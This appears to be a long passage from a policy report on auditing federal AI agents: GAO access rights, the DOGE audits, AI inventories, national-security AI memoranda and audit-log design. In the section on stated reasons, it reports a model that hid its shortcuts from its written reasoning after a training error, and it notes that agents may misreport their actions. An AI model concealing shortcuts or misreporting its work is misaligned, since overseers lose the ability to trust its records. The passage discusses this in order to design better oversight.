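GAO can also rely on the standard audit clause in negotiated federal contracts (FAR 52.215-2), which lets the comptroller general examine a contractor's "directly pertinent records" about transactions under the contract, including computer data. That probably covers a log of the agent's work. But the clause doesn't require the contractor to create or keep any record it wouldn't otherwise keep, so a vendor that deletes its logs after 30 days may have none to provide. GAO can subpoena a private company's records only if a law or an agreement already gives it access to them.

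Model weights are the hardest case. An agency that downloads an open model has a copy on its own machines, but a court might call the file a tool rather than a record. A federal court in Washington treated some software as a record under the Freedom of Information Act in 1993 because the program was closely tied to the data it processed, but a federal court in California reached the opposite result over a different program in 1998. If the vendor hosts the model, the agency receives only the model's answers. GAO would then face *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), in which the Supreme Court kept it from examining records of a drug company's research and marketing costs under fixed-price contracts because they weren't directly pertinent to the contracts. A company that trains one model for all its customers would argue that its training data and weights aren't directly pertinent either.

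Auditors would rarely learn much by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model. They would want to run the model on test cases and change one detail at a time, such as the applicant's profession. It isn't clear that a right to "inspect" a record includes a right to experiment with it.

A contract could settle most of this with a clause along these lines:

> Every prompt, instruction, tool call, output and log entry that the system receives or produces under this contract is a record of the agency, wherever the contractor stores it. This includes instructions the contractor wrote. The contractor will keep these records, and each version of the model it uses, for six years. On request, it will give the agency, its inspector general and the Comptroller General copies of the records, and will let them test any version of the model under the confidentiality duties that bind the agency.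 The contractor will obtain the same terms from its subcontractors.

The last sentence matters because the company that signs the contract often buys the model from another company. Vendors would object to the cost of storage and to outsiders testing their products, and would raise their prices or ask for a shorter period. The agency also has a reason not to insist, since it would be paying for a better audit of itself. Congress could require the clause in every contract for an agent, but the clause still couldn't override a certificate or a valid claim of executive privilege.

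### The audit of DOGE's access

GAO's audit of DOGE, the White House's cost-cutting team, shows how much the right to inspect matters when agencies resist. The audit concerned people, not AI agents, but auditors would ask the same questions about an agent with a login: which systems it could enter, whether it could change data or only read it, and whether it followed the security rules.

GAO's *DOGE* (2026) describes work from March 2025 to September 2026 at six agencies: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Department of Education, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Small Business Administration (SBA). A January 2025 executive order had required agency heads to ensure that DOGE's central office got "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and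 computer systems.

Four of the agencies, the CFPB, Education, NOAA and the SEC, reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems. These held contracts, grants, personnel files, financial records and personal information. VA and the SBA didn't answer when asked which systems their teams could use. Even at the four that answered, GAO couldn't establish the extent of the access, such as whether a given team member had permission to view personal information or modify data.

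Only the CFPB, Education and the SEC supplied any evidence on whether the teams followed security rules, and it was incomplete. According to GAO, the CFPB showed that six team members had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training, but gave no evidence that the rest had completed the training. Education produced signed rules of behaviour for five of its six members and didn't respond to repeated requests for the sixth. The SEC showed that one member had a background check in 2017 but wouldn't confirm that the person had passed. An auditor can learn something about individuals from records like these, but can't tell whether the controls worked.

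Bracken (2026) adds in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* that two of Education's six members had access to its systems and network. The department disputed a report that one of them could see personal information, but didn't clarify whether anyone had administrative privileges or could delete website content. The CFPB confirmed various levels of access to eight systems.

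GAO had too little information to determine whether anyone had misused the data. It reached definite findings in its audits of a Treasury bureau and the labor board, where it got much more of what it needed.

### The agencies' grounds for refusing

NOAA's general counsel told GAO that GAO lacked authority to audit at a ranking member's request. DiMolfetta's *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority. Bureaucracy Times' *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026), a blog post mocking the agencies, names the SEC as the other and says the SEC would accept requests only from a committee or its chair.

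The objection has some merit, since the law on evaluations mentions requests from committees, and a ranking member is not a committee. But the same law lets GAO act on its own initiative. If the comptroller general adopts an audit as GAO's own, it shouldn't matter who suggested it. *Walker v. Cheney* also began with a request from ranking members, and the judge dismissed it without ruling on this question.

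The CFPB, Education and the SEC cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. Section 716 has no general exception for litigation. Bracken quotes GAO's reply that it had "routinely obtained this kind of information" from these and other agencies in earlier cybersecurity audits. The law also holds GAO to the same confidentiality requirements as the head of the agency, which addresses most concerns about personal data. Leaks are still possible, and an agency in court may reasonably fear that a document given to an auditor will reach its opponents. The agency could address that risk by agreeing with GAO on how to handle particular files.

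The CFPB also complained of an undue burden and said that GAO's questions showed a "fundamental lack of understanding" of how the executive branch manages its staff. According to Bureaucracy Times, the bureau's lawyers called the audit a "fishing expedition" and declined a closing meeting. Bureaucracy Times also reports that VA confirmed in June 2026 that it would neither answer nor explain why.

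The administration argues more broadly that GAO has become a tool of the opposition. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* describes two letters by Mark Paoletta, who was OMB's general counsel before he led the CFPB's side of the dispute. He called GAO's questions about frozen spending "voluminous, burdensome, and inappropriately invasive" in his letter from OMB, and wrote from the CFPB that "hyper-partisan Democrat members" were behind a separate audit of the bureau's staff cuts. The Daily Herald reports that OMB's director, Russell Vought, has questioned whether GAO should exist at all.

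The lawmakers who asked for the DOGE audit were Democrats. That is a good reason to read GAO's findings sceptically, but it doesn't explain why an agency can't name the systems it gave a team access to. The party out of power will usually be the one that wants an audit.

Resistance to GAO predates this administration. NOTUS reports that GAO accused the Biden administration's Education Department of "regularly" delaying information, and members of Congress had to step in. GAO then exposed errors in the federal student aid application, which 432,000 fewer people submitted as a result. In a separate audit that ended in May 2025, about a senator's hold on military promotions, none of 12 generals, admirals and civilian defense leaders would talk to GAO.

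Refusals seem to have become more common. GAO's leaders told staff in May 2026 that they faced "significant access issues", and named OMB, the SBA, and the departments of Housing, Commerce and Education as especially uncooperative. GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need". She also said GAO doesn't track how many audits run into problems, so nobody can check what share of its work "most" covers.

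A second DOGE audit was somewhat more successful. For GAO's *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026), auditors asked 25 agencies about DOGE staff who also held posts in the Executive Office of the President, and 15 had responded by 23 July 2026. The Department of Homeland Security sent its documents the next day, about six months after GAO's request and too late for the report. The Executive Office answered some questions but provided no training records, financial disclosures or interviews. GAO identified 206 people from court filings, public statements and agencies' responses, but it couldn't describe the post Elon Musk had held.

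GAO can sometimes work around a refusal like this when the agency publishes enough data. In *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database*, Bracken (2026) reports that the CFPB declined that year to answer routine questions about how it maintains its consumer complaint data, and referred GAO to public information. GAO tested the data for gaps and errors and judged them good enough to describe trends since 2018, but it couldn't verify the bureau's own claims about unreliable complaints. The CFPB's general counsel, Victoria Dorfman, called the concern about data quality "a non-existent issue" and said the bureau's complaint work was going well. An AI agent's logs usually have no public version. If the border agency refused to explain how the screening agent records a refusal, GAO would have little to rely on beyond the agency's press releases.

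### The state of the overseers

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal. Trump said that such dismissals were common practice and that some of the inspectors general hadn't been doing their jobs. Ronald Reagan had dismissed every inspector general in 1981, but Congress didn't require advance notice until 2008.

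Eight of the dismissed IGs sued, including those from Education, VA and the SBA. The dismissals had left three of the six agencies in GAO's DOGE audit without a Senate-confirmed IG before the audit began. The government argued that the notice requirement unconstitutionally limited the president's power to remove officials. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate the plaintiffs, because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. In practice, the law gives an IG about a month's notice before removal and gives Congress a written reason it can dispute. A month could be long enough to copy an AI agent's logs and report what is in them.

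Money and staff have also become scarcer. In autumn 2025 OMB withheld funding from the council that coordinates the IGs, saying that the IGs had become corrupt and partisan, and later released part of it. In a letter to 24 agencies, House Democrats accused the administration of "starving" IGs of resources and reminded the agencies of their duty to cooperate (Garcia 2025). The letter is partisan, but the fall in staff supports part of its complaint. An office that is losing people will find it hard to hire the data specialists it needs to audit an AI agent.

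Even IGs who are still in office can't always interview an agency's leaders. The Federal Reserve OIG (2026), which is also the CFPB's inspector general, examined the bureau's staff cuts and cancelled contracts but couldn't interview its leaders. It reported this as a limitation, and the leaders commented on the draft in writing. Written comments are a poor substitute when the subject is an AI agent, because the auditor can't follow up an answer such as "staff review all outputs" by asking how many staff do this and for how long.

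GAO belongs to Congress, but the president nominates its head, the comptroller general, for a 15-year term, and the Senate confirms the nominee. A bipartisan commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025. In November 2026, Democratic congressman Steny Hoyer objected that Trump was nominating one of Vought's deputies at OMB without input from both parties (*Hoyer Statement on Republican Efforts to Bypass GAO Comptroller Selection Process*, 2026). A nominee from OMB might turn out to be independent, but the choice matters because only the comptroller general can send a formal demand under section 716 or start a lawsuit, and the law doesn't require them to do either.

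## Finding out which agents exist and which rules bind them

An overseer can't demand an AI agent's logs without knowing the agent exists. The yearly list of US civilian agencies' AI uses reveals little about what an agent can do. AI in national security systems falls under separate, partly secret rules, which President Trump replaced in June 2026.

### The civilian rules

The main civilian rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), an OMB memorandum known as M-25-21. It requires agencies to list their AI uses at least once a year, send the list to OMB and publish a version of it. Congress wrote the inventory into law in 2022, so a president can't simply abolish it, but the requirement will lapse around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it.

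Agencies have further duties when a use is "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on things like a person's rights, safety or access to government services. A use can be high-impact even if an employee makes the final decision. The agency must test the AI before using it, assess its impact, keep monitoring it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must also offer a timely human review or appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document all this, and must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

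M-25-21 presumes that risk assessments of foreigners seeking travel approval are high-impact, so the screening agent would normally have to meet these duties. Someone who didn't help develop the agent would have to review its impact assessment, but that reviewer would work for the same border agency.

Agencies can avoid these duties in several ways. An official can decide in writing that a use on the presumed list isn't high-impact. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a duty that would increase risk overall or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are of "limited scale and duration", but the memorandum sets no numerical limits. A trial of the screening agent on 5% of applications would still affect 2,000 people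 a day.

The widest exemption is for AI that is a component of a national security system. Under federal law, these systems include any that an agency must protect at all times as classified. If the border agency's engineers put the screening agent and the classified watchlist in one system, the agency could argue that M-25-21 doesn't apply to either. If the agent runs on an ordinary network and sends names to a separate watchlist service, the memorandum does apply, though a refused traveller would notice no difference.

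The Pentagon must follow the rules for high-impact AI outside its national security systems, but it doesn't have to list the uses those rules cover.

### How agents appear in the inventory

OMB published the latest inventory, for 2025, on April 14, 2026. It lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase over 2024, while Brookings found 69%. The percentages differ because Government Executive starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, whereas Brookings' percentage implies about 2,140.

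Under OMB's instructions, agencies state on the form what problem the AI solves, what it produces, who supplied it and whether it involves personal information. The form has no field for the features that make an agent different from other AI, such as which tools it can use, which databases it can change, how many steps it can take without a person's involvement, or who writes its instructions. It does have a multiple-choice field called "AI Classification", but the instructions don't list the choices. A chatbot that explains visa rules and an agent that refuses applications could therefore have similar entries.

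Agencies may also report 20 common commercial uses collectively, including drafting documents, sorting incoming email and searching for agency information. This avoids repetitive entries for tools such as a word processor's writing aid. But an agent that can read every personnel file might also fit under "searching for agency information". The agency must list that agent separately if it is high-impact, so whether it gets its own entry depends largely on how officials apply that label.

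The consolidated inventory lists 110 uses that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that many agencies said the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision, a definition she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, said it would be much easier to determine whether AI played any part in a decision.

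Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that carried the older risk labels, 175 were marked high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. The 32 include nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including software that sorts threats for FBI field offices. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since the criteria had changed. Eight uses gained the label for the first time.

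In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes to be high-impact, but only where the AI is a principal basis for the decision. The same argument could exempt many agents. The IRS's pilot agent builds a case and an employee decides it, so the IRS could say that the employee's judgment is the principal basis. That claim is hard to believe if the employee reads only the agent's summary.

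### The rules for national security systems

From October 2024, President Biden's memorandum NSM-25 and the framework published with it governed AI in national security systems. The framework identified high-impact uses, set minimum safeguards for them and required agencies to inventory them every year. It also banned some uses, including letting AI make the final determination of a person's immigration status or entry to the country. A screening agent that refused travellers on its own would have come close to breaking that ban.

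On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". Its new accountability clause forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because such surveillance was already illegal. The clause also makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for compliance, which gives an inspector general a particular official to question. However, it doesn't specify what that official must test, record or report.

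NSPM-11 left the details to three documents due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026:

- a policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, which should match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate"
- a classified annex on sensitive national security issues
- an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons.

The Committee on National Security Systems and OMB were to write the governance policy. A week after NSPM-11, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established the committee with members from the Pentagon, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, OMB and the National Security Agency. A National Security Council staff member chairs it. The chair and members all answer to the president, and no inspector general has a seat on the committee.

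It is unclear whether any of the three documents came out on time. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued for an update to the weapons directive, and there seems to have been no news of a revised version since. NSPM-11 doesn't require anyone to publish the governance policy, so the policy could be in force without the public knowing. A congressional committee with cleared staff could ask for the policy and the annex by name. If the policy doesn't exist yet, an auditor examining a classified agent would have to rely on general law and older departmental guidance.

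NSPM-11 ends with a clause, standard in presidential directives, stating that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. M-25-21 likewise creates no rights for the public. A traveller therefore couldn't sue the border agency merely for breaking either memorandum and would have to rely on another law. An inspector general could still use both memoranda as the standard for an audit, and Congress could ask why an agency ignored them.

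The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to rights without telling agencies how to protect them. The group also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because the Constitution protects noncitizens in the United States too.

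The administration replies in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single vendors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, also welcomed the new memorandum. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* points to the memorandum's updated military policies and its plans for more technical staff.

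*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) defends parts of the memo. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memo requires both speed and safeguards and sensibly places accountability with those who already have authority. He also wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but asks whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out the memo.

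Nguyen and EPIC are partly describing different things. Nguyen is right that NSPM-11 orders common testing methods and a test range, which might make classified agents safer than the old framework did. EPIC is right that the published text no longer contains a list of forbidden uses or minimum safeguards that an outsider could check, though the unpublished policy may restore some of them. A president can also cancel either memorandum at any time, as happened when NSPM-11 cancelled NSM-25 and its framework in one sentence. Nguyen's proposal would deal with this weakness too.

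### What auditors found

Agencies already have many instructions on AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements in laws, executive orders and guidance, as well as ten executive-branch groups that oversee or advise on AI. Many of the requirements concern matters such as training and research and would never limit an agent. OMB, which wrote much of the guidance, declined to meet the auditors. By July 2025, agencies had carried out only four of the 35 recommendations from GAO's earlier review of AI inventories. In March 2026 GAO reported that OMB's guidance didn't fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

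At the IRS, the tax inspector general looked for evidence behind the inventory's entries. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that only one of the five AI uses examined had documents describing how staff had tested the data. Managers said staff had done the checks but documenting them hadn't been a priority. That may well be true, and five cases are a small sample, but auditors can't confirm undocumented checks.

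The IRS also told the inspector general that it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline in M-25-21. Without waivers, the IRS should have stopped using those systems in April.

The Pentagon keeps its own count of AI uses. Officials told auditors that it had reported 378 as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October. All of GenAI.mil might count as one use, in which case the entries wouldn't help anyone find a particular agent that staff have built on it.

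As of February, the Pentagon office that promotes "Responsible AI", the department's term for safe and trustworthy AI, had filled three of its ten authorized posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit Oliverio covers. Officials blamed other priorities. During that period, four parts of the department had problems they thought the council could have helped with.

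GAO also asked ten Pentagon bodies about one AI use each. In four cases, respondents said none of the project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and in three they weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). Ten chosen cases can't show how common these problems are. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing gap.

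### Europe's register and its closed section

The European Union's AI Act sets up a central register of high-risk AI, and public bodies must record which of the listed systems they use. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national supervisors can read. The screening agent would go in that section, because the act classifies assessing the security risk of would-be entrants as high-risk.

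The closed section contains less than the public one. For a public employer's recruitment software, anyone will be able to read a short description of the data it uses and how it works, along with summaries of its effects on fundamental rights and data protection. The act leaves all of that out of the closed entries. Parliaments, audit offices and courts can't open the closed section either, so they would have to use their own powers to get the information.

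The act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" makes this exemption narrower than the American one. An agent that screens tourists and also helps an intelligence service should stay on the European register, whereas M-25-21 may exempt the same agent just for being part of a national security system.

Nobody yet knows how well the closed section works. The duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026, but a July amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as border control, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original act also gave AI in the EU's large border databases, including the travel authorization system ETIAS, until the end of 2030 to comply.

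### What the screening agent's entry should show

A better register would give cleared overseers more than the public gets. The screening agent's entry could be divided like this:

| Field | Public | Cleared overseers only |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Screens travel applications; the law that allows it | Any classified legal opinion |
| Powers | Can approve, refuse or refer; can't edit the watchlist | Every tool and account, with its permissions |
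| Data | Application forms, earlier trips, a security watchlist | Names of the databases; rules for matching names |
| Results | Yearly totals of approvals, refusals and successful appeals | Daily refusals by nationality, profession and reason |
| Model | Vendor and product | Exact version; instructions and the date of each change |
| Testing | Who tested it, when, and the overall error rate | Test cases and failures |
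| Rules | High-impact status; number and subject of waivers | Full reasons for waivers; classified policies that apply |
| Responsibility | Office in charge; how to appeal | Names of the officials who can change the instructions |

Results are the hardest field to divide. Monthly refusal counts for a small country could show its intelligence service that a name had been added to the watchlist, but a yearly total for all countries is unlikely to reveal that. Publishing the vendor's name might help an attacker slightly, but it also lets outsiders notice when one company supplies half the government's agents.

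Some agents are so sensitive that the agency can't admit they exist. It could publish only a yearly count of those agents, perhaps rounded, and give the full entries to cleared overseers. OMB already requires something similar for waivers. An agency that withholds a high-impact use from its public list must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many duties it has waived for each.

A register can't hold a separate entry for every agent on GenAI.mil. One workable rule would be to list an agent individually if it can change an official record, spend money, contact someone outside the agency or affect a person's rights. The agency could report the rest as a total for each platform, along with the widest permissions any of them has.

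Security officials could object that a single list of every secret AI agent would be very useful to a foreign spy. To limit that risk, the central register could give only a code and a contact for each of the most sensitive agents, while each agency kept the details on its own classified network. An overseer would then have to visit several agencies to compare their agents, which is slower but probably worth it if only a small number of agents are handled this way.

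### Finding agents nobody listed

An agency may leave an agent off its inventory on purpose, or because the office that compiles the inventory didn't know the agent existed. Brookings notes, for example, that the inventories don't account for the AI that DOGE deployed. An overseer can look for missing agents in records the agency keeps for other reasons.

Contracts are a good place to start looking for agents, since contractors are involved in most of the AI that agencies put into operation. But the company named on a contract may not be the one that made the model. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude through a contract with the software company Palantir. An auditor therefore has to ask for subcontracts and lists of components. If staff download an open model for free, there may be no contract.

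Computing bills can reveal agents that contracts don't. Vendors usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Suppose the screening agent uses 2,000 tokens for each of its 480,000 daily actions, or 960 million a day, and the agency's other listed agents use 240 million. If the bill is for 1.5 billion tokens, something else used the rest:

1,500 million − 960 million − 240 million = 300 million tokens a day.

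At the same rate, that would be enough for 150,000 more actions. The explanation could be innocent, such as a long test or staff using a chatbot. Under a flat-rate licence the bill wouldn't show the difference, so the auditor would need the vendor's usage figures. For a model on the agency's own computers, the auditor could instead use records of how busy the chips were.

An agent also needs a login to read or change anything. Agencies keep lists of the accounts they give to software, usually with each account's owner and permissions, and an auditor can match each account to an entry in the register. An agent that uses an employee's login won't be on that list, but its speed may reveal it. The screening agent performs more than five actions a second around the clock, which no border officer could do.

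The owner of a database can help too. If another agency runs the watchlist, that agency's logs show which accounts searched it, and the border agency can't edit them. Even if someone hid an agent on an in-house computer, using an open model and a borrowed login, its searches of the watchlist would appear in those logs.

Lists of computer systems provide another check. Federal systems need a security authorization before they operate, and OMB's form has a field for the name of the authorized system behind each AI use. NSPM-12 requires every agency to keep a yearly inventory of its national security systems and to report how many it has of each kind. It also set up a working group to classify civilian agencies' systems by kind. If the border agency says the screening agent is missing from the civilian inventory because it belongs to a national security system, an inspector general can ask which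 system and check that it was in the national security inventory before anyone asked.

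## Keeping a record of what an agent did

Once an overseer has found an agent, the agent's audit log is the main evidence of what it did. The log lists chronologically the agent's instructions, what it read, what it did and who authorised it. The screening agent has no memory beyond what the agency stored, so a step missing from the log usually can't be recovered.

### What an entry has to hold

A good log lets an outsider who has never seen the agent reconstruct one of its decisions. Ordinary computer logs are too thin for this, because they typically show that an account opened a file at a certain time and leave out what an AI model was told to do with it. Here is a fuller entry, for the last of the 12 steps in one of the screening agent's cases:

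| Field | Entry 44,706 |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 02:14:07 UTC |
| Case | Application 7731-0952, step 12 of 12; previous step in entry 44,698 |
| Agent | Screening agent, copy 17, using its own login |
| Authorised by | Head of traveller screening, order 118: may approve, refuse or refer; may read the watchlist but not change it |
| Model | Vendor's version 3.2.1, settings file 9 |
| Instructions | Version 212, in force since 21:40 on 2 November; written by officer 4471, approved by officer 2086 |
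| Input | Application form; results of steps 1 to 11 |
| Sub-agents | Name-matching agent, copy 3, called at step 6 (entry 44,656) |
| Tool call | Set status to "refused", reason code 7; the case system accepted the change |
| Output | Refusal notice to the applicant, with a link to the stored copy |
| Requests declined | None |
| Agent's stated reason | "Name and birth date match a watchlist record" |
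| Human override | None at this step |

Suppose the traveller complains. An investigator notices that somebody changed the instructions about four and a half hours before the refusal, and compares versions 211 and 212. If version 212 has an extra line about applicants from one town, the log entry shows who wrote it and who approved it. Without the version number, the investigator might see that refusals rose in November but would have to guess why. To keep entries short, the log can store each version once and refer to it by number.

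If an officer later reverses the refusal, the reversal gets a new entry that refers to this one. Nobody edits the old entry, because a log that staff can change afterwards is poor evidence.

The record should include requests the agent declines, which designers could easily forget because no action follows a refusal. Suppose an official asks the agent on Monday to list applicants who attended a protest, and the agent refuses. If a reworded request succeeds on Thursday, the Monday entry is the best evidence of what the official wanted.

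The link to sub-agents matters because an agent can hand part of its work to another agent, and without the link the record would end at the handoff. If the name-matching agent treated two different people as one, the error will be in that agent's entries, and the screening agent's own steps will look reasonable.

The software that runs the agent should write these entries, rather than the language model, because a model reporting on its own actions can omit one or describe one that never happened. The databases the agent searches also keep logs, which an auditor can compare with the software's entries.

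### The agent's stated reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an agency can log that text. The text is another output of the model, and it may not describe how the model reached its decision, even though it reads like an explanation.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training error at Google that made this problem worse. Google was penalizing a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which could have passed for an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

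Google must have had another way of detecting shortcuts, because it counted ones the model didn't mention. An auditor who had only the reasoning the model wrote would have concluded that it was behaving better. Even before the error, the model left some shortcuts out of its written reasoning.

The agent's reasoning is still worth logging because it can reveal wrongdoing, though it can't rule it out. If the screening agent writes that it refused a woman because she is a journalist, an investigator has a strong lead. The investigator learns very little from a million entries that never mention journalists. Investigators can also compare the reasoning with the agent's logged actions. If the agent writes that it checked an applicant's earlier trips but the log contains no search of the travel records, the stated reason is wrong, whatever caused the error.

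Some vendors give customers only a summary of the reasoning, which is even weaker evidence. The log should show whether it contains the reasoning itself or a summary, and an agency could ask the vendor whether it ever used the content of the model's reasoning to train the model.

### Whose action it was

Many people give an agent their own login because that is the quickest way to get it working. Everything the agent does then appears in the log under that person's name. An employee could be blamed for an agent's mistake, or could blame the agent for something they did themselves.

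*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Much of the technology already exists. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access, a central service can issue the agent a short-lived digital pass. The pass can identify the agent and the person it is acting for, and limit what it may do. The watchlist would check the pass before answering a search and record the pass in its own log. Many agents instead use an API key, in effect a long password for software. Anyone who copies the key can use it, so a log entry made with one proves only that somebody had the key.

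The post also warns about relying on human approval, because people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. If an officer signs off 400 of the screening agent's referrals in an eight-hour day, each gets an average of 72 seconds, even with no breaks. The log would show 400 human decisions, but an auditor would also want to know how long the officer had each case open and what was on the screen.

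There is no federal standard yet for agents' identities or logs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out NIST's plan for a project on the subject. They asked the public how to make agents log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk that November. By then NIST had published a summary of the comments and was asking for more. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now calls the systems "SI agents", for "Super Intelligence", so it helps to search for federal guidance under both terms.

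Although no standard exists for recording what an AI agent did, auditors can hold an agency to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which GAO used when it examined DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment systems.

### What the logs showed at Treasury and the labor board

GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) concerns two DOGE employees who had access to systems at the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the part of the Treasury that processes most federal agencies' payments. The bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 controls GAO selected, including collecting audit logs and regularly reviewing them.

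Those logs worked well for the employee who had an account. The employee could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. For about a day, the bureau also let the account change data in one of them, after an administrator misread an access request that had been amended several times. GAO could check what the account had done, and found no sign of any changes. An agent's log should likewise include both the permissions officials approved and those the agent actually had, since the two can differ.

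The other employee had no account and viewed data "over the shoulder" of bureau staff, who opened the systems. The logs therefore had no entries linked to the employee, and the bureau couldn't give GAO a full list of the systems involved. An official who asks an agent to look something up has similar access. The database records the agent's login, so unless the agent's own log names the official, nobody can tell who asked for the information.

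The bureau also missed a breach of its own rules. On January 30, 2025, the employee with the account emailed an unencrypted file to two DOGE staff at the General Services Administration without approval. The file contained the names of more than 350 people and the amounts they had received from the US foreign aid agency. The bureau's leak-prevention software didn't flag the email because it was set up mainly to catch personal data going outside the government. Bureau staff found the email when they examined the employee's laptop after the employee had left.

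Treasury lawyers told GAO that reviewing every such email to other agencies would be infeasible, which is believable given how many payments the bureau handles. GAO recommended either blocking unencrypted payment data automatically or including email to other agencies in the regular reviews. Officials had judged the disclosure low-risk because the file held no Social Security numbers or addresses. They couldn't document whether the privacy officer agreed, because the conversation was by phone and the privacy office's director had since retired.

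GAO's review of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers, workers and unions, didn't cover the month of the alleged misconduct. An IT employee at the board told Congress on April 14, 2025 that DOGE staff had arrived in March, unlawfully entered the board's case files and let outsiders take data. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a separate report with the same main title, found that two DOGE staff on loan to the board didn't enter its systems between April 16 and July 25. GAO began the review period on April 16, when the loan agreements started, to avoid overlapping with the board's inspector general, who was investigating the March allegations.

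That was a sensible way to divide the work, but somebody who reads only the headline could think that GAO had cleared DOGE of allegations it hadn't examined. The accounts whose sign-ins GAO checked were created on April 24, so their logs couldn't have shown anything about March. An auditor who checks only an agent's official login would likewise miss anything the agent did earlier under another login.

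The board had also deleted the two employees' accounts on its personnel systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to see them. GAO therefore couldn't verify what the accounts would have allowed, although board officials said one of them could have been used to purge personnel documents. Deleting unused accounts is good security practice, but the board could have saved a copy of the permissions first. An agency that retires an agent should save a copy of the agent's permissions before deleting its account.

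### What agencies must keep

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions, and they may destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Material that isn't a record has no such protection, so how easily an agency can delete an agent's log depends largely on whether the log is a record.

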